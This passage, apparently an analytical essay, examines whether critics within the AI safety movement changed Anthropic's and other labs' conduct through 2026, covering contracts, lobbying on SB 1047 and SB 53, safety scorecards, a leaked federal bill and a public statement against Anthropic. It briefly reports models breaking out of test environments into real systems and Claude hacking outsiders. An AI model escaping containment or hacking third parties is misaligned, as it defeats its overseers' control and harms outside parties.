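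If McCandlish's dates are right, Anthropic began changing its contracts two weeks after the OpenAI story and some weeks before Habryka's post. That would contradict Mikhail Samin, a campaigner who published the fullest case against Anthropic on the EA Forum in late 2025 and who says the company changed only once its practice became public. The OpenAI scandal would then explain the new contracts, and Habryka's post would explain the admission and the release of people who had already signed. But outsiders can't check the June date, and Anthropic said nothing in public until someone challenged it. Anthropic's practice was also less serious than OpenAI's. A startup founder who commented had received two severance templates from top-tier Silicon Valley advisers, and both contained the same two clauses. An employee who refused to sign usually gave up some weeks or months of extra pay.

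Lab employees have since criticized their employers openly. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that two colleagues still at the company backed parts of it. One of them, Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nobody has shown that the 2024 changes made this easier, and both colleagues might have spoken anyway. Not every company followed, and in 2026 outside reviewers still faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

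### The disputed promise about the frontier

Criticism achieved far less in the argument over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, talked to Amodei and believed there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen recalled understanding from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first. Samin, citing unnamed sources, says Nishad Singh of FTX, another early investor, had the same impression.

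Hubinger remembered it differently. Before he joined Anthropic, he understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models. He said he had basically never heard of a promise until Claude 3 came out, although he often talked to senior staff. Habryka replied that another Anthropic employee had told him the idea was widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who saw that employee's words in private, disputed Habryka's reading of them.

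The written record contains no promise by Anthropic to stay behind its rivals. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also said it had trained its first Claude in spring 2022, held it back, and begun releasing it once the gap to public models was smaller. A reader could easily take that for a policy of staying behind. But the responsible scaling policy Anthropic published six months later restricted models by how dangerous they were and set no limit on how far ahead of rivals they could be.

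In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, advertising it as a model that "sets a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding" (Anthropic, 2024). One LessWrong commenter pointed out that, except on a test of graduate-level science questions, it was not much better than GPT-4 and did worse than OpenAI's newer version of it. Some defenders therefore thought only the marketing had crossed the line. Habryka answered that if a company's own public statements don't count as evidence, nobody can hold it to anything.

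Anthropic's response came mostly from individual employees. Some told a critic at a social event that staying behind the frontier had been a de facto priority for a time but never a policy. Hubinger thought an honest miscommunication had grown as people repeated it, and Habryka offered to bet that he was wrong. The company kept releasing models it presented as the best available. The only direct loss to Anthropic recorded is that Gwern, who had sometimes shared ideas with the company, said he would probably stop for a while.

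Samin writes that Amodei made this promise to many people. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Amodei left at least two well-informed listeners with a reassuring belief, which the company did not correct. Even a commenter who thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier considered its leaders either dishonest or careless in predicting their own behavior. Samin's argument is stronger when it relies on Anthropic's written statements. *Core views on AI safety* also said that Anthropic should act as if alignment might prove extremely hard until it had enough evidence otherwise. Samin contrasts this with Amodei's remark in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would escape control.

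### SB 1047 and SB 53

Anthropic had more influence on California's SB 1047 than its critics had on the company. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and take precautions against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state could have sued them for poor precautions before anything went wrong. In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

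Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic's proposals "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". The changes would have fallen under the jurisdiction of every committee in the legislature, giving each another chance to kill the bill. In August, lawmakers dropped the proposed agency from the bill and limited lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. By Samin's count, they met five of Anthropic's requests in full and three in part, and refused one. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

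Samin complains that this letter was not a letter of support. He says that letters of support in Sacramento conventionally have the word "support" in the subject line, and that the governor's staff would not have counted Anthropic as a backer without it. Anthropic had followed the convention in July, so it presumably knew the difference. A letter of support might not have changed Newsom's mind, however. He vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost even where their use carried little risk.

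Some of Samin's other charges go further than the documents do. He says Anthropic opposed any enforcement before harm occurs, but the changes it proposed in its July letter would have kept enforcement against companies that failed to write or follow a safety plan, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He also says Anthropic wanted to remove whistleblower protections, when it proposed narrowing them to reports of false statements or broken safety plans. He blames Amazon, an Anthropic investor, for Anthropic's opposition to a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their largest customers. That is a guess about motive, since Anthropic's stated objection was that the rule duplicated federal requirements.

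He is more convincing on Jack Clark, another co-founder. In 2025 Clark warned that the fines in New York's RAISE Act were a real risk to smaller companies. Whether or not he knew it, this was wrong, because the bill covered only developers that spent over $100 million on computing power.

Anthropic softened its position on SB 1047, but Samin himself mainly credits its employees. His anonymous sources say leaders first told staff that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, then backed down when staff objected. Outside critics may have given those employees arguments to use.

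A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei has since said that the company played a key role at a politically dangerous time and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities and requires an anonymous internal channel for them, so part of the Right to Warn letter is now law. Lawmakers had moved closer to what Anthropic already wanted, since Amodei had said publicly that summer that he wanted state laws limited to transparency, and SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. Critics of Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 therefore have a weaker claim to credit for the endorsement.

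### Scorecards

Outside groups have also tried grading labs, hoping companies would compete for better marks. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in spring 2024. He listed things a lab should do for safety, weighted them by importance and gave each company a percentage score. Anthropic came first with well under half the available points. Stein-Perlman ran the project largely alone and later stopped maintaining it.

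In the thread about non-disparagement agreements, a commenter called Zach, evidently Stein-Perlman, also pressed Anthropic directly, reminding it that it had promised a year earlier to set up a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its models. Anthropic announced an expanded bounty in August 2024. The reminder may have helped, but the company had already made that commitment to the White House.

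The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is now the most prominent scorecard. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights. The institute then averaged their grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) |
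|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, meaning its plans for keeping control of far more capable AI. One of the graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The grades also depend on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, so a low grade can partly reflect disagreement with the institute's politics.

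There is little sign that grades change behavior. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and four other companies also published or updated theirs. But the Future of Life Institute connects those updates to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU, which are a stronger incentive than a grade. Over the same period, all four top companies retreated from their pledges to pause, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. A company can therefore look safer than its rivals on this index while getting worse, as long as its rivals get worse too.

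### The leaked federal bill

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The loudest complaint was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Critics feared the draft would override much of what states like California had passed and replace it with something weaker. Mowshowitz thought passing the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.

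Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise that part of the draft to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Critics also objected that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a dangerous model, but Cimino defended a meaningful legal standard as a guard against abuse and offered more dialogue. He said the draft's threshold for catastrophic risk came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit it.

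*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that Cimino was adjusting details and missing the main problem. Mowshowitz argued that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also thought a company willing to offer this text as its opening position had revealed what compromises it would accept.

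Nathan Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, made the broader case against the company. He listed nine things that in his view made it hard to say what Anthropic was:

1. It had set up an in-house team to design chips.
2. It had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power.
3. Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It was spending heavily on computing power to speed up AI research.
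5. It had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.
6. It had created a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on using models internally.
7. It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by misconfiguration, and later walked this back.
8. It had commented, after an agreement between the White House and AI companies, that "you can't do safety from second place".
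9. It had circulated the draft bill.

Amodei replied at length on X on October 21. He thanked Calvin for his work and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei treated the first four items as ordinary business and defended the fifth and sixth as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the last three could have gone better and took responsibility for them.

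He then listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when stronger protections against hacking were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei also cited strict filters against biological weapons, SB 53 and a refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were real but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them in several cases. Nothing on the list shows that critics caused these decisions, and Amodei presented them as the company's own strategy.

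### What the successful cases had in common

Critics are more effective when they name a specific act that a company can undo. OpenAI could strike out a clause, and Anthropic could promise to redraft a paragraph. But Anthropic could not undo the release of Claude 3 Opus, and a company can't tell from a C+ grade which decision to reverse.

The effect on a lab's speed seems to matter more, however. Labs have so far yielded to public criticism mostly where yielding did not slow them down. Anthropic's promise to pause was specific, and critics had spent more than two years warning the company not to abandon it, but Anthropic dropped it when keeping it threatened its competitive position. Amodei's answer to Calvin followed much the same pattern. He gave ground on a letter, a comment and a draft, all of which Anthropic could easily disown, but defended the chips, the computing power and the freedom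 to keep scaling.

Evidence from insiders also made a difference. OpenAI's reversal followed leaked papers, Nanda could confirm Habryka's allegation because he had signed one of the agreements himself, and the dispute over the draft bill began with a leak. The argument about the frontier promise rested on memories of private conversations and stalled. Staff can also add pressure, as Anthropic's apparently did over SB 1047. Meta has recruited far fewer people on a promise of safety, which may be part of why it still enforces a type of agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic gave up.

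Politeness is a weaker explanation. Calvin, whom Amodei called constructive and honest, got a long reply and three concessions, but Anthropic also made a second, fuller admission after Habryka called a co-founder's statement a lie.

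## Whether criticism within the movement helps its opponents

Advocates of restraint who make the unity argument worry less about how labs will react to criticism than about who else will hear it. Legislators and journalists have limited time to spend on AI risk, and a quarrel over whether Anthropic kept its word uses some of it up. The quarrel also divides people who nearly agree, such as Alexander and Bensinger, who would both welcome a global pause. A lobbyist who wants no regulation can call Anthropic's warnings a sales pitch, and will sound more believable when quoting a critic from within the movement who has worried about AI for twenty years.

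Critics of Anthropic reply that loyalty also helps the movement's opponents. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) called AI companies flawed messengers about AI risk because listeners can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit them. People may suspect safety advocates of the same things if they seem to be shielding a company. Openly attacking the company makes it harder to believe that AI safety is a corporate scheme.

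Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, goes further and explains why she targets Anthropic even though she thinks other companies may be more evil. In her view, Anthropic does the same harm as its rivals by trying to build superintelligence, and adds a harm of its own by safety-washing, or using safety language to look responsible without reducing risk. She says it has spread the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. Her title adapts a Roman senator's demand that Carthage be destroyed, and advocates of unity dread seeing lines like it quoted.

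If the unity argument is right, we would expect public fights to draw attention away from AI risk and opponents of regulation to repeat the critics' words. If the critics are right, we would expect opponents to exploit the movement's ties to labs and to find advocates without such ties harder to dismiss.

### Accelerationist attacks on Anthropic

Accelerationists, best known by the label "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), want AI built as fast as possible and oppose most safety regulation. David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated their complaint about Anthropic in October 2025. Replying on X to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his hopes and fears for AI, Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit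 yourself, often by adding costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brendan Steinhauser, a safety advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI, defended the movement but not Anthropic, telling TechCrunch that Sacks was worried because the movement was growing and people wanted to hold AI companies accountable.

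Sacks was responding to an essay by an Anthropic co-founder, so his accusation didn't depend on the movement's internal critics. Their research into Anthropic's lobbying undermines his claim that the company was driving state regulation, because Anthropic had asked California to weaken SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 only three weeks before Newsom signed it. But Samin's count of the concessions Anthropic won on SB 1047 is decent evidence that the company shapes laws to its liking, which is half of what Sacks alleged.

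Groups distant from Anthropic were also suspected of working for an AI company that autumn. In the same week, Nathan Calvin of Encode disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab, and it sought records from Encode and several other nonprofits about whether Musk was behind their criticism.

By the summer of 2026 much of the industry was at odds with Anthropic. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and OpenAI signed a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic was the only major lab that refused to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as isolated but still arguably the strongest lab in the world, with a valuation of $965 billion. The hostility had commercial and political causes that would have existed even if every safety advocate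 had kept quiet.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By Newton's count the post had 159 million views within about two days. Hubinger replied in support, saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That reply drew another 41 million views.

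This harsh public attack on Anthropic by one of its own researchers did not draw attention away from AI risk. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that the public's attention to AI rose more in a week than it had in the previous year. Senator Bernie Sanders took up Coxon's warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

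Coxon was only partly responsible for the surge. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI staff had published several worried posts the weekend before he resigned. Soon afterwards, the heads of the labs began calling for a slowdown, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also credited those calls with adding to the surge. Hubinger had been saying similar things for years to far smaller audiences.

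Anthropic responded mildly. A spokesperson said in City AM's article *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that the company had always been open about the "unprecedented risks" and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The spokesperson also cited Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a guide to when it should slow down. The policy was a weaker guide than before, because seven months earlier Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

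### Who amplified the backlash

Opponents of regulation reacted within days. Accounts on X began calling safety advocates doomers, woke, or agents of a paid influence campaign. Donald Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was spreading these attacks. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts pushing the story, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time but spiked right after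 Coxon resigned.

Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future. He also found frequent posters with no known industry ties, including the conspiracy-minded broadcaster Mike Adams and a few people on the left who dismiss AI risk as company hype.

The method can show that well-connected accounts took part in the backlash, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much of it they produced. Johnston searched for accounts that were already spreading the story, so his sample can't show what share of ordinary skeptics had reached the same view on their own. A link between an account and a company doesn't prove coordination either, because people with the same interests often post the same things in the same week. Johnston is also a party to the fight, since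 he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies and that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the safety message too.

The content of the attacks matters more to the unity argument than their origin. The lines of attack listed above rely on association with effective altruism, with the left, or with METR, and none relies on something a safety advocate said about Anthropic. Johnston thinks METR drew fire because of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Amodei published soon after Coxon resigned. If so, an allied safety group was attacked for its closeness to a lab. Some accounts also accused people who warn about AI of entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic. This is roughly what critics of Anthropic said would happen.

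But the evidence went against the other half of their case. Coxon had left Anthropic shortly before it sold shares to the public, probably giving up millions of dollars, and had said explicitly that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Former employees were still among the main targets of the backlash. Independence gives fair-minded listeners a reason to believe someone but does little to deter people who want to discredit him.

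### Alexander's reply to the corporate-plot story

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, Alexander (2026) called three versions of the corporate-plot story clearly false. In the first, companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. In the second, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the public comes to trust only a few big companies with a dangerous technology.

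His best evidence comes from people with no stake in the labs. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. He also named people who gave up money or status to speak, including Coxon, Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and risked about $2 million by refusing its non-disparagement agreement. Researchers who already worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, but even a much lower figure would count against the view that the companies invented the worry.

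Alexander also cited evidence that lab leaders held these fears before they had anything to sell. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows Amodei debating strategy with Yudkowsky when Amodei did not work in technology at all. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies could cooperate. Alexander added that a plot of this kind would be incredibly dumb.

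This settles whether the fear is sincere, but not whether the companies' policies serve their interests, since someone can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that his own firm finds easy to follow. It also bears on the dispute within the movement, though Alexander may not have intended that. He opposes telling labs to stop unilaterally, yet the people who best support his case never joined a lab or publicly left one. The movement could not make his first argument if its best-known members had all worked at Anthropic or praised it. But his second argument depends on readers believing that Amodei means what he says, and critics who call Anthropic's concern for safety branding make that harder.

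### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

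The Center for AI Safety has described its role in the statement in two ways. On the day of the statement, the center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the effort. The second version is more plausible, since the statement's contact addresses belong to the center. The center should have been clear about this from the start, especially since it complains about misleading branding.

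Many of the signatories had been criticizing Anthropic for years. They include Soares, Samin, Miotti, Johnston, Leahy (who now works for ControlAI) and the PauseAI leaders Elmore, Joep Meindertsma and Maxime Fournes. Irving also signed, although he works on technical safety and usually argues more mildly. Other signatories want the opposite policy, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Hendrycks told Constantin (2026), for *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognize the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance is good for everyone.

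The document's wording made this alliance possible. It mentions AI escaping human control only when describing Anthropic's warnings, so Verdon could sign without conceding that the danger is real. It accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy, a charge people can accept whether they think the company should take its warnings more seriously or stop issuing them.

"Self-serving regulation" works the same way. To Soares or Elmore, it can mean that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, a complaint the center made in its announcement. To an accelerationist, it can mean that Anthropic wants rules that would cripple startups and open models, as Sacks had alleged a year earlier. The phrase gives a motive but not whether the regulation was too weak or too strong, so it serves both camps. It is the clearest case in the dispute of safety advocates putting their names to words that their opponents can use. "Anthropic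 lobbied to weaken AI safety bills" would have been just as short, but with that wording they would probably have lost Verdon's support.

The damage may be small. At least one newspaper understood the complaint as the center did. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) ran under a line about critics accusing the company of retreating on its regulation promises. Anyone who has seen the names of Soares, Hendrycks and Max Tegmark on the page will also find it hard to maintain Sacks's theory that AI safety is a front for Anthropic. Coverage like *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) makes the theory less convincing too. Nolan reported in Fortune that prominent safety figures had broken with the company, and quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

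A narrower statement might have achieved the same thing without helping accelerationists. The signatories ask Anthropic for nothing specific, and labs have mostly yielded to demands to reverse a specific action.

Anthropic's public defense has been general. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to get AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to its vision, a statement that doesn't address the lobbying or the weakened pledges. Amodei had answered the charge of racing more directly in October, though not in a way that would satisfy Zarkesh. In his reply to Calvin, he argued that a race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company running it is at the frontier, and said he had learned this repeatedly.

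No prominent safety advocate has publicly said that they declined to sign and explained why. Hendrycks claimed that some groups stayed away out of fear, but he didn't name them. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose names headed the center's 2023 warning about extinction, are missing from the signatories displayed on the site, but that doesn't show that they refused. They may have disagreed, not wanted to be listed with the other signatories, or never been invited.

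### What followed

According to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, the list grew from about 430 signatures on the evening after publication to more than 1,000 by November 24. On the day of the share sale, over 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

Investors bought the shares anyway. The sale raised more than $81 billion, the largest amount any company has raised by going public, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, but Nolan reported that its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by November 28. No one can infer the effect of a three-sentence statement from swings that large in both directions. Investors had also already seen the main warning, because Anthropic's prospectus mentioned "catastrophic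 or existential risks to humanity".

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, but would continue smaller-scale research. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

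Outside criticism may not have produced this concession, even though it came twelve days after the statement and required Anthropic to give something up. Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, and more than 1,000 lab employees had endorsed the idea in July. If pressure played a part, the case for crediting Coxon and the staff who agreed with him is at least as good as the case for crediting the critics. The concession may also be smaller than it sounds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

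### Experiments on radical flanks

Researchers have studied a related question in other movements, which is whether a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. They call this the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was more radical for some participants than for others.

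When the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more, and supported it more. Radical aims pursued by ordinary means did not have this effect.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week disrupting traffic on London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organization. However, the radicals themselves usually lose support. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protest lowers support for the movement that carries it out.

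These results only partly apply to the fight over Anthropic. PauseAI and MIRI pursue radical aims through ordinary tactics, such as essays, petitions and lawful protests, and the experiments found that groups with this combination did not benefit moderates. The studies also measured what the public thought of a group, not how a legislator chooses between two bills or how a lab decides whether to train a model.

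The bigger difference is that both wings of the movement in the experiments pressed the same outside opponent, and the radicals helped by making the moderates look mild. Anthropic's critics attack the moderates themselves and say that their mildness is a fraud. Participants in these studies never read one animal rights group accusing another of lying, so the experiments can't show whether such an accusation discredits the moderates, the accusers or the cause. If the same contrast works here, it may well help Anthropic, whose draft bill looks like a sensible middle course beside a demand to shut down frontier AI. Amodei had already presented the RSP as a middle course in 2023.
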